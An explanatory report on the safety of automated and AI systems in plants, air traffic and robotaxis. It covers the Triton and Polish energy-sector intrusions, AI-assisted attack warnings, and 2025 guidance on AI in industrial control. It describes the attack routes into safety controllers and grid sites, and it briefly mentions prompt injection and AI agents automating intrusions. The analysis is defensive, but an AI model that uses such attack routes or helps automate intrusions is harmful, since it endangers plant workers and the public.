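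The Yokkaichi design avoids the restriction because the AI is outside the safety functions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that gives non-binding guidance, distinguishes this arrangement, in which conventional safety functions protect equipment controlled by AI, from AI inside a safety function. It also covers the use of AI to design safety functions.

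The next edition of IEC 61508 will address AI more directly by sorting software into technology classes. Class I software can meet existing safety standards. Class II software cannot fully meet them, but engineers can identify other methods to give it the necessary properties. A draft published by BSI, Britain's standards body, applies the standard to class II only together with extra requirements from ISO/IEC TS 22440.

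Neither document is ready. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*), and IEC (2026) lists 13 November 2026 as the close of voting on one part of that edition. The part of TS 22440 that gives application examples was still a committee draft in April 2026. The final texts may not settle the main difficulty, which is how to verify and validate machine learning in safety-critical applications. Ladkin (2024) calls this an open question in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a critique of the ISO/IEC report.

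Japan already had more specific guidance when the AI began controlling the valves. Three government bodies responsible for industry, fire safety and labour had issued it through the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. The *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021) prohibit assigning a safety function of SIL 2 or higher to a machine-learning component. If an assessment calls for SIL 2, the company has to change the design, for example by adding a separate interlock.

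Below that level, the guidelines rate how much the plant depends on the AI to avoid harm, based on how bad the result of a wrong output could be and whether a person stands between the output and the plant. If the worst outcome is a scratch, an AI that only supplies information to an operator gets one of the lowest ratings, 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, but if its output goes directly to the equipment, the company normally has to carry out a full SIL assessment of the safety systems. Independent interlocks can reduce the severity the company has to assume, and a separate mechanism that limits or overrides the AI's output can lower the rating by one step.

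Reinforcement learning can in principle continue on the live process, but the guidelines require tests before operation starts. Under the guidelines, companies should verify the simulator fully, limit the range of the AI's output and keep checking its performance. They should also update the model whenever the equipment or operating procedures change, which fits poorly with Yokogawa's claim that keeping the same model after changes to the plant was a strength. A model may well tolerate such changes, but the company would need to retest it to know.

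Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency published a worked example for the guidelines, based on the Yokogawa and JSR system. In the example, the AI recommends valve settings and an operator decides whether to use them. Since 2022, the plant's AI has been connected directly to the valves, which puts it in the strictest category, so the example's assessment does not cover this arrangement.

Hiroshi Tanoguchi, a Yokogawa vice president, said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* that the company had checked the model using the government's guidelines. Yokogawa's project leader and the ENEOS manager who worked with him had both served on the committee that drafted the guidelines, so they knew the requirements unusually well but were also applying rules they had helped write. Tanoguchi said that companies do their own inspections and evaluations under such guidelines,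 and that the industry needs third-party guidelines to regulate what suppliers can deliver.

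## The Triton attack and the 2025 guidance on AI in industrial control

The accident rates in the Yokkaichi example hold only if each layer of protection fails by chance. In 2017 intruders took control of a Saudi petrochemical plant's safety controllers, which are meant to shut the process down in an emergency. Nobody has reported that they used AI, but every AI system that a plant connects to its equipment adds a route intruders could use.

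### From the office network to the safety controllers

US officials have not named the plant. Hart Energy reports that the British government said it was in Saudi Arabia and that others had already identified it as Petro Rabigh, a refinery complex on the Red Sea.

According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the intruders first entered the company's ordinary computer network, then moved into its operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that control physical equipment, and then into the safety system. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* reports that they reached the safety system through the distributed control system, which had some connection to it. They then installed malware, now called Triton, that added their code to the safety controllers'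 memory and gave the intruders complete remote control.

The attackers used Triton in June 2017 and again in August. Bugs in the malware caused several controllers to register a fault, and the plant automatically went to a safe state. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) attributes the shutdown to a failed check of the controllers' code. Investigators looking for the cause found the malware. The US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* counts two emergency shutdowns, so the first apparently did not expose the attackers. Even after August, they broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

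The attackers' purpose is less certain than their route. Investigators from the security firm Mandiant, quoted by Security Affairs, judged with "moderate confidence" that the attacker was developing a way to cause physical damage and had shut the plant down by accident. The US indictment alleges that Triton was designed to let the refinery run unsafely while everything looked normal. It charges an employee of a Russian defence ministry research institute, but no court has ruled on the allegations. The malware worked only on one model of safety controller with particular software versions, so someone had to study that equipment first, which supports the idea of a deliberate attack on safety. The same group spent almost a year inside a second facility before it reached the safety engineers' workstation, according to a report by the security firm FireEye that CERT-EU (2019) summarises.

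### Reliability figures and intruders

A safety integrity level (SIL) describes how often a safety function fails by itself. Suppose a process would have an accident once in ten years without protection, and its safety function fails once in 1,000 demands, the weakest performance that SIL 3 permits. Suppose also that an intruder has a one-in-1,000 chance each year, an invented figure, of taking over both the control system and the safety system and deliberately causing an accident.

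| Case | Accidents per year | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|
| Chance failures only | 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Chance failures and attacks | 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011 | 900 years |
| The same, with a safety function ten times as reliable | 0.00001 + 0.001 = 0.00101 | 990 years |
| The same, with the original safety function and attacks ten times less likely | 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002 | 5,000 years |

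A more reliable safety function barely helps, because an intruder can switch it off however rarely it fails by itself. Making the attack harder helps far more, but no real plant can confidently estimate the probability of a successful attack, which depends on who wants to harm the plant that year and how skilled they are.

The intruder also chooses the timing. An accident normally requires the control and safety systems to fail at the same time by chance, but an intruder who controls both can disable the shutdown first and then raise the pressure.

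The fail-safe design protected the Saudi plant, since a fault in the safety controllers stopped the process. But the fault came from bugs in the malware, and a corrected version might have stayed hidden until the plant needed its safety system. A spring-loaded relief valve would still have worked, because it has no software for an attacker to change.

Companies connect safety systems to control systems because operators want to see the safety readings on their usual screens and one shared network costs less than two. But a connection that carries commands gives an intruder in the control system a way to disable the safety system as well. Engineers multiply the two layers' failure probabilities because the layers have separate boxes, sensors and power supplies, but one person can now defeat both layers despite that separation.

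The FBI recommends putting safety systems on isolated networks and never connecting their engineering workstations to any other network. Where other systems need safety data, a one-way gateway can send it out without letting anything back in. The safety controllers have a physical key switch with a "PROGRAM" position, and the FBI advises companies to audit the keys and show operators an on-screen alarm whenever a switch is in that position. USB sticks and other portable media can still carry malware into an isolated network, so staff have to scan them before use.

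### Sabotage in Poland

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers sabotaged at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, two combined heat and power plants and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, covers most of the attack. The team did not disclose the attack on the smaller heat and power plant until August 2026.

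At the wind and solar farms, the attackers got in through devices that combine a firewall with a remote-login gateway. These devices accepted logins from the internet with only a password, and many controllers behind them still had their factory passwords. The attackers loaded corrupted software onto some controllers, making them restart endlessly, and deleted the files on others. Some controllers could have checked that new software was genuine, but nobody had switched this feature on.

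The grid operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating. The destroyed controllers handled communication and remote commands, which the turbines and solar panels did not need to produce power. CERT Polska warns that the attackers had enough access to put generation at risk too. Losing all 30 sites would still not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. In two cases the attackers also disabled protection relays, which detect and isolate electrical faults, so a farm that kept generating was not necessarily safe.

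The larger heat plant supplies nearly half a million customers. Suspicious activity there had begun by May 2025, but the team could not confirm that the same attackers were responsible. On 29 December the attackers launched a program to destroy the data on the plant's computers. Antivirus software did not recognise the program, but another security tool that monitored decoy files raised an alert when they began to change. The tool stopped the destruction on more than 100 machines where the program was already running, and later blocked a modified version.

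The attackers got further at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reconstructs their route. They went from a wind farm's firewall to a mobile router connected to a private mobile network managed by a grid operator. Any device on that network could contact any other. The attackers found a controller at the heat plant that still had its factory password, and entered the plant's OT network through that controller. They also tried and failed to log in to the plant's own firewall, but by then they were already inside the plant's network.

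The attackers explored the network for a week. On the morning of the attack, they stopped three Siemens controllers and set passwords to keep the staff from restarting them. The steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. At about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, the operators began to reset the controllers and reload the control programs from backups. No customers lost heat or electricity. Contractors were doing maintenance at the time, so the plant first blamed them and reported the event for information only.

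The grid operators' separation rule let their own systems exchange data with the farms only over simple serial links, which are hard to attack through. But no rule covered the mobile router's administration page, which the attackers used. CERT Polska now advises companies to trust a private mobile network no more than the internet if they can't check its configuration, and to block devices on it from contacting each other unless they need to.

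### AI in attacks by late 2026

AI had a small part in the Polish attack. CERT Polska believes that a language model wrote a function in the program that destroyed files at the manufacturing company. The function overwrote only about two-thirds of each file, apparently to save time, but this took longer than overwriting the whole file would have.

By August 2026, US agencies were warning of an "active threat" to Siemens S7 controllers, the same family as those the attackers had stopped in Poland. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that unidentified attackers were searching the internet for exposed controllers and preparing AI-generated attack scripts disguised as monitoring tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) lists manufacturing, energy, water, and food and agriculture among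 the sectors at risk.

The warnings became broader in December. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reported "numerous incidents" in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The victims included federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. CISA found that the agents used familiar techniques to exploit familiar weaknesses, but worked faster and attacked more targets. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reported that a spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

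On 5 December the FBI followed with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI; an executive order requires the term, as Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI dates the campaigns to at least October and says the attacks, which hit several infrastructure sectors, were largely automated from reconnaissance to data theft.

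These warnings are good evidence that AI-assisted intrusion has become common, but weak evidence about physical damage. Stealing data is different from stopping a turbine, and the August warning described preparations to attack controllers. However, the FBI notes that AI-driven attacks quickly combine several minor configuration errors into one route. The attackers reached the smaller Polish heat plant by this kind of route, and an automated attacker might need much less than a week to explore such a network.

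### The joint guidance on AI in plants

On 3 December 2025, less than four weeks before the Polish attack, CISA, ASD's ACSC and seven other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The nine agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Their four principles are to understand AI and train staff in its risks, consider whether the plant needs AI or an established method would do, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

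The agencies place AI in the Purdue model, a standard way of dividing a plant's computers into layers.

| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and motors | None directly, but the data can train models |
| 1 | Controllers for single machines or processes | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Operators' screens and supervision of one process | Detecting early signs of equipment faults |
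| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Predicting maintenance, advising operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business and corporate networks | Language models and AI agents for business tasks, analysis of exported plant data, detection of attacks |

**Data flow.** An AI system at level 4 needs plant data. The agencies prefer that the plant push this data out, through one-way transfers where possible. A permanent connection into the plant would be easier to set up, but it could give an attacker a way in. With a one-way transfer, someone who took over a maintenance predictor could falsify its advice but could not use the connection to reach a controller. One-way transfers out of the plant do not work for an AI that sets valves, as at Yokkaichi, because its commands have to travel into the plant. Such a system is easier to protect if it runs inside the plant's own network. The agencies advise buyers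 to ask whether a vendor's product can work on site without constant internet access, since some equipment now comes with built-in AI that needs it.

Operators should set thresholds at which the plant switches from the AI to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies give no numbers, so each plant has to choose its own. A plant might switch if a liquid level stays more than 8% from its target for five minutes. The threshold should not depend on the AI's own sensor. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI can lose the skills needed for manual control. They recommend training staff to check the AI against other sensors and their own senses.

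**Logging.** The agencies want the AI's inputs and outputs logged with timestamps, under an identity that no person or other machine shares. Staff at the smaller Polish plant mistook sabotage for a contractor's error. Similarly, if an AI system sends commands through an operator's account, investigators may be unable to tell its mistakes from the operator's or an intruder's. The log also has to be stored somewhere safe. When the Polish operators reset their controllers, they erased the records on them.

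The agencies' firmest advice is that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their reason is that these models can make up plausible but false information. An operator who asks why a pressure is rising might get a convincing explanation based on a reading that does not exist. These models can also be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

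### Weak points in the guidance

The agencies state that following the guidance is voluntary. It is also less exact than Japan's guidelines, which bar machine learning from safety functions of SIL 2 or higher. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn against language models but list "maintaining a known safe state" among the uses of small models on controllers. That phrase could easily describe a safety function, and the agencies don't say how reliable the model would have to be.

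The agencies also acknowledge that international AI standards mostly address ordinary business computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. They point operators to European standards on the cybersecurity of AI. Those standards do not specify what failure rate an engineer should claim for a model that controls a pump. The next edition of IEC 61508 may help with this.

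The agencies' worked example also has a gap. A fictional company wants an AI system to predict generator failures 30 days in advance, and the only listed risk is that the company might replace equipment too early. A failure that the AI misses is more dangerous, especially if staff have stopped doing their own inspections. The agencies mention this overreliance elsewhere but not in the example, so a company that copied the example could repeat Boeing's mistake of assessing the wrong failure.

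The example does require false alarms to be rare, which is a demanding standard. Suppose a generator fails once in five years and the AI makes a prediction every day. If it wrongly predicts a failure on 1% of days, it produces 3.65 false alarms a year against 0.2 real failures. With about 18 false alarms for each real failure, staff would soon learn to ignore its warnings.

The agencies advise plants to limit AI control of equipment without human involvement, partly because AI may respond too slowly for some processes. Keeping a human in the loop is difficult in such processes because people respond even more slowly, and nobody can approve each action when a process becomes dangerous within seconds. An operator could approve each valve movement at Yokkaichi, but this would use up much of the labour the AI saves.

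As a partial answer, the agencies suggest calling in a person at set points, for example when a measurement crosses a safety threshold. This works if the process can wait safely for the person to decide. If it can't, crossing the threshold has to trigger an automatic interlock, and people's role is to choose the limit in advance and review what happened afterward.

### The case for AI in plant defence

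Speed is the best argument for automating a plant's defences. At the larger Polish heat plant, the destructive program was already running on more than 100 computers when the security tool stopped it. The plant would have lost many of them if a person had needed to approve each intervention. The FBI now recommends automating basic containment, such as cancelling stolen passwords and isolating affected systems, and having staff review the action afterwards.

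AI could also detect an intrusion earlier. At the smaller plant, a controller that normally exchanged data with the grid operator began scanning the network and trying to log in to the firewall at least eight days before the sabotage. Controllers rarely behave like this, so a model trained on normal traffic would have had a good chance of detecting it. A list of permitted connections would also have caught it, and CERT Polska recommends one. AI is more useful where intruders imitate legitimate work, as they did at the larger plant by using the same remote-desktop connections as the staff.

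Security companies that stand to benefit from this argument contributed to the joint guidance, including Darktrace, Palo Alto Networks, Nozomi Networks and Fortinet. The attackers entered the wind and solar farms through firewalls made by Fortinet. The Polish evidence also supports automation more than AI, because the tool that saved the larger plant's computers relied on decoy files.

Detection is a relatively safe use of AI because it can work on data copied out of the plant, and a false alarm only takes up staff time. Containment is riskier because disconnecting a controller by mistake could stop a turbine and cause the disruption the attackers wanted, whereas the same mistake with an office laptop only interrupts someone's work. CISA advises organisations to decide on containment actions and test them before an incident. A plant that did this could let software isolate office computers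 immediately, but disconnect a controller only after engineers had shown that the process keeps running, or stops safely, without it.

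## The 2023 failure of UK flight planning and its identical backup

On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control received a plan it could not handle and shut down, as its designers intended. A backup took over, ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too. No aircraft was harmed, but the failure disrupted the journeys of more than 700,000 people. The software contained no AI, and no attacker was involved.

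NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over the UK, ran its own investigation of the failure. The Civil Aviation Authority, which regulates NATS, appointed a panel of outsiders, whose report is *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024). The two reports agree on almost all the facts but disagree on whether the software should have shut down.

### One valid flight plan

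Before an airliner flies through controlled airspace, the airline files a plan that lists named points along the route, called waypoints. Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, adds further waypoints and sends the plan to the countries on the route. The file that reaches Britain contains both the airline's route and Eurocontrol's longer list. NATS's flight plan processor has to pick out the UK part of the route for the controllers.

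At 08:32 the processor received the plan of a French Bee flight from Los Angeles to Paris, due in UK airspace four hours later. It worked through the plan as follows:

1. In Eurocontrol's list, it found the points where the flight would enter UK airspace (APSOV) and leave it (SITET).
2. It looked for both in the airline's route. APSOV was there, but SITET was not, because Eurocontrol had added it.
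3. Airlines do not have to list the exit point, so the processor tried the next point on Eurocontrol's list, ETRAT. That was missing too.
4. It tried the point after that, DVL, which stands for Deauville in France. The airline's route did contain a DVL, but this one was Devils Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away.

The aircraft would pass Devils Lake long before it reached Britain, so the processor now had a route that left UK airspace before entering it. It raised a critical error and disconnected itself to prevent a false route from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same, and the whole sequence took less than 20 seconds.

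The flight plan broke no rules. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a name with another, and NATS had planned for this. Its design guide described a way of extracting the UK route that would have ignored any duplicate before the entry point, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left that step out of the code. NATS had not turned every step in the guide into a formal requirement, and no test covered this one. On the 737 MAX the code followed a bad rule, whereas here it omitted a good one. Developers of aircraft software must trace each requirement to code, which is meant to catch such omissions.

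In June 2024 a NATS engineer ran the same plan through the original 2018 version of the software. That version also lacked the step, but a separate check detected that the result was invalid. The software then set the plan aside for staff to enter by hand and moved on to the next one. The supplier rewrote the software in 2021 to support new routes in the upper airspace over Scotland, and the new version lacked the check. NATS had never known about the check, so it could not notice that it was missing. The CAA audited neither version because it thought them unlikely to introduce significant safety risks.

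### Six hours by hand

The processor handles about 800 flight plans in a busy hour, while staff typing them in could manage about 60. Staff had seven terminals at Swanwick, the main control centre, but the plans came out of a single printer, in a format they had to translate as they typed.

The controllers' system always stores the plans for the next four hours. Normal service could continue for less than four hours because airlines keep changing routes and departure times, and the stored plans become less accurate without updates. After about two hours, NATS decided to restrict traffic.

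| Time | Limit on flights per hour | Repair work |
|---|---|---|
| 08:32 | None | Both processors shut down |
| 09:06 | None | On-site engineers call a specialist, who helps from home |
| 10:12 | None | The specialist agrees to come in to restart the hardware |
| 11:00 | 360 | The specialist is still travelling |
| 11:53 | 360 | NATS calls its own design expert, six minutes after the specialist arrives |
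| 12:30 | 60 | Restarts have failed, and the stored plans are about to run out |
| 12:39 | 60 | NATS calls the supplier |
| 13:00 | 30 | The supplier has just explained how to isolate the plan |
| 14:27 | 30 | Automatic processing resumes |
| 18:03 | None | The last restrictions end |

Restarting did not help because the French Bee plan was still first in the queue of the messaging system that feeds the processor. A plan leaves this queue only when the processor confirms receipt. The processor shut down before it could, so each restart delivered the same plan again. The engineers had set up a pause, but it held back only new messages. They believed no data was reaching the processor, so they ruled out a single bad plan and searched for a more complicated fault.

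The supplier had built both systems and knew how they worked together. It found the solution within about half an hour, but NATS's procedure was to contact it last, after three levels of NATS's own engineers. The specialist was at home because it was a public holiday, although it was also one of the busiest days of the year. NATS scheduled its engineers around planned maintenance rather than traffic. Nobody was in overall charge of the incident.

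Automatic processing resumed 1 hour 48 minutes after the call to the supplier. If NATS had called at 10:00, the system might have been back before noon, before the severe limits began. But the fix might then have taken somewhat longer, because the engineers' earlier work helped the supplier rule out other causes.

The CAA estimated that about 300,000 passengers had their flights cancelled, 95,000 had delays of more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

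### Was it right to shut down?

The design did well on safety. NATS searched its radar data and safety reports and found no safety incident caused by the failure. A false route could have misled controllers about where an aircraft was going.

But the processor was more like emergency cooling, which has to keep running, than a valve, which is safe once closed. After it stopped, aircraft already over the Atlantic kept coming, and the information about them kept getting older. Air traffic stayed safe because NATS could hold other aircraft on the ground and staff gave priority to flights already in the air. The shutdown moved the problem to airports, where some passengers ran short of medication.

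NATS gave the panel two reasons why the system stopped instead of skipping the plan. The error prevented the software from completing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue, and the software could not determine whether one plan was affected or many. The supplier added that later messages can amend earlier ones, so skipping a plan might corrupt later updates to it. The panel still concluded that the system should have set the plan aside. The 2018 version had set aside this same plan, which supports the panel's conclusion.

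NATS's reasons do point to the conditions under which a system can safely reject one input and continue:

- **The fault must be confined to that input.** A route that fails a check does not affect the next route. If the processor's map of waypoints were corrupted, every later plan could be wrong, and stopping would be the better choice.
- **Someone must deal with the rejected item in time.** An aircraft whose plan the software silently drops will still arrive. Staff at Swanwick had four hours to type in one plan.
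- **Rejections must stay rare.** A simple counter can distinguish one bad plan from a general fault. For example, the processor could set aside up to 60 plans an hour, the number staff can type, and shut down if there were more.

The same staff could also take any updates to a plan they were handling, which would answer much of the supplier's concern.

The backup needs its own rule against processing an input that has just stopped the primary. The supplier agreed in hindsight. Many commercial messaging systems already move a message to a separate queue after a set number of failed deliveries, but NATS's system had no such function.

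NATS immediately installed filters for this type of plan and corrected the software three weeks later. The CAA has since said it will work with NATS to make sure the processor can also continue after unforeseen errors.

### What 15 million good plans proved

The processor had handled more than 15 million plans in five years without this failure. By the 3/*n* rule, that record gives 95% confidence that the rate of such failures was below one in 5 million plans. At 3 million plans a year, this still allows up to 0.6 failures a year, or one every 20 months. A first failure after five years is consistent with any rate from about 0.01 to 0.6 a year, so the record doesn't show whether NATS was unlucky.

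Even the five years are open to question, because the version that failed dated only from 2021. NATS replies that the earlier versions never received such a plan either, so the whole period still shows how rare these plans are. But NATS originally inferred that no such plan had arrived because the two processors had never both failed. The 2018 version would have passed the plan to staff without failing, so the lack of shutdowns before 2021 is not evidence that no one had filed one. If the 2021 version had run for two years, its own record would be consistent with up to 1.5 failures a year.

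The 2021 version processed more than 400,000 test plans before it went into service, some of them with other combinations of duplicate waypoints. If one plan in 5 million triggers the fault, 400,000 typical plans have only an 8% chance of including one that does. A tester who started from the design guide could have written such a plan by placing one duplicate before Britain and the other just after it. The guide already contained the step that would have dealt with the flight that caused the failure. NATS and the supplier both said that nobody could reasonably have foreseen the circumstances, but that is true only of the particular flight.

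### Would different software have helped?

The two processors had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, which protected them well against a fire or a power cut. But they ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so any software error would be a common-cause failure. NATS told the panel that the backup was mainly there for hardware faults. NATS uses different software in the main and backup versions of its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but considered this too expensive for flight plans. Neither NATS nor the supplier knew of any air traffic service that did this for flight plans.

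Different software on the backup might have helped. The 2018 version, for example, would have set the French Bee plan aside and kept the service going. But both versions lacked the same step from the design guide, so they made the same original mistake and differed only in how they handled the result.

Knight and Leveson provide firmer evidence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and did not allow them to discuss it. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random cases. Its answers were checked against those of another program, which had already been tested on several million cases.

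Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures had been independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some parts of the task were easy to get wrong. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Students at both universities made the same mistakes, as did the most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

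The published failure counts also make it possible to compare different kinds of backup. The figures below are averages over all pairs of the 27 programs.

| Backup program | Cases per million on which both fail |
|---|---|
| A copy of the first program | 700 |
| Another student's program | 13 |
| A program that fails independently | 0.4 |

When one student's program failed, another student's would have worked about 98% of the time, while a copy would always have failed too. But the two students' programs would still have failed together more than 30 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. One program caused half of all the failures, so a different group of students might have produced quite different numbers.

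Supporters of the method attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), the two researchers answered that some critics had misdescribed their work. They had acknowledged from the start that the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, that most of the students had less than a year's experience outside their degree courses, and that the result might not extend to other tasks. They had claimed only that a system built from multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that multiple versions were useless.

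Later researchers mostly debated how useful the method is and what causes the shared faults. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Hatton showed that multiple versions can still give useful gains even when their failures are not independent, and Bishop found that gaps and ambiguities in the specification were an important source of shared faults. Knight and Leveson used a specification that had already been corrected in an earlier experiment, so their students' shared mistakes probably came from the difficulty of the task.

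### Using one AI to check another

NATS objected to using different software for the backup mainly because of the cost, and that objection is now partly out of date. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made it much cheaper to write a program, and that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. But NATS also counted the cost of integrating a second version and assuring its safety, which remains even when the code is cheap to write.

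Versions written by AI may also be less varied. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* points out that programmers who learned from the same materials tend to misread a specification in the same way. Language models have far more of their training material in common than those 27 students did.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would agree a third of the time. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they came from different companies. Those models are now old, but the 2026 test in which all 67 models missed the same 5%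 of mathematics questions suggests that the problem persists.

Suppose a company gives 10,000 tasks to two AI models and compares their answers. Each model gets 500 wrong, and both are wrong on 200 of the same tasks. These numbers are invented, but the 60% comes from the study.

| | Errors as correlated as this | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks both models get wrong | 200 | 25 |
| Same wrong answer, so nobody notices | 120 | 8 |
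| Different answers, so a person has to look | 680 | 967 |

The comparison still exposes 380 of the first model's 500 errors, so it is well worth having. But 120 errors slip through, where someone who assumed the two models' errors were independent would expect 8. Using the second model would also require people to review about 54 of every 800 tasks. At 800 tasks an hour, that is close to the limit of what the staff at Swanwick could type.

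The 120 shared errors are also worse than the NATS failure in one respect, because they trigger no alarm. Both NATS processors failed, but they detected a problem and raised an alarm. When two models agree on a wrong answer, their agreement may make people more confident in it.

A checking model is more useful if it works out its own answer before seeing the first one and draws on different information. Otherwise, one outdated document can cause the same error in both answers. Where possible, a conventional program should also check the result. The check that disappeared in 2021 relied on the fact that an aircraft cannot leave UK airspace before entering it. A few lines of code can test a route for this, whether a person, a conventional program or an AI model produced it.

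## Robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout of 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes. Waymo had designed its cars to request confirmation from a person in uncertain situations. This rule is sensible for one car, but that evening hundreds of cars with the same software faced the same problem and relied on the same remote staff, who could not respond fast enough.

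### What happened that evening

At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Some waited up to three days to get it back, according to KQED's *San Francisco Blackouts Raise Concerns about PG&E and Robotaxis*.

Three days after the fire, Waymo gave its account in a blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns crossing. On the day of the fire, they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from Waymo's remote assistance staff that it can go, and waits until someone replies. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages.

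More detail came out in early 2026 in two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which oversees robotaxi services. One was from Waymo (2026). The other, SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also spoke for the city's police, fire and emergency management departments. Together they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Some traffic lights are already dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
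| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 15:00 | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have power cuts |
| 17:00 | Requests to remote staff rise far above the usual number |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 17:32 | Firefighters set out for another fire, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
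| 17:55 | Waymo suspends rides and tells its cars to park or return |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives its largest number of reports about the cars |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and that the company logged as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Workers had to fetch the car in at least 63 cases, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA). The SFCTA's figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis is actually the number of stops.

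Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. But the count leaves out waits shorter than two minutes, and it doesn't distinguish a three-minute wait from an hour spent blocking a junction. Waymo at first kept even the total confidential, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported, and it has not published how long the stops lasted.

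The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 14:00 and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. The true numbers are probably higher, because city staff were too busy to record everything. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves, while the city found at least four such incidents.

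Emergency dispatchers, already handling about 40% more calls than on an average day, also had to queue when they called the hotline that Waymo runs for police and fire crews. They made 31 calls and spent a total of 2 hours 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call took 53 minutes. The blackout had therefore overloaded both the service that could release a stopped car and the phone line for reporting one.

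### Why the queue grew so fast

Waymo's cars share remote staff as a backup, whereas each 737 MAX had its own pilots. Sharing staff is economical as long as the cars need help at different times. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how many remote staff it has for each car, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose 800 cars each send one request for help an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. One person can answer 120 an hour, so seven people are enough if the requests arrive evenly. If a blackout makes each car send ten requests an hour, the company needs 67 people. With 20, almost three times the number it normally needs, it can answer only 2,400 of the 8,000 requests each hour, so the backlog grows by 5,600 an hour.

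The backlog can't keep growing at that rate, because a car waiting for an answer sends no new requests. But every car in the backlog is stationary. Twenty people release 2,400 cars an hour, and each car drives for six minutes before it has to send another request. Once the backlog levels off, about 240 cars are moving and 560 are standing still, with an average wait of 14 minutes. More than 500 cars would be stationary within a quarter of an hour.

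| Remote staff | Questions per car per hour of driving | Cars standing still | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | about 720 | 51 minutes |
| 20 | 10 | 560 | 14 minutes |
| 40 | 10 | 320 | 4 minutes |
| 67 | 10 | about 60 | 30 seconds |
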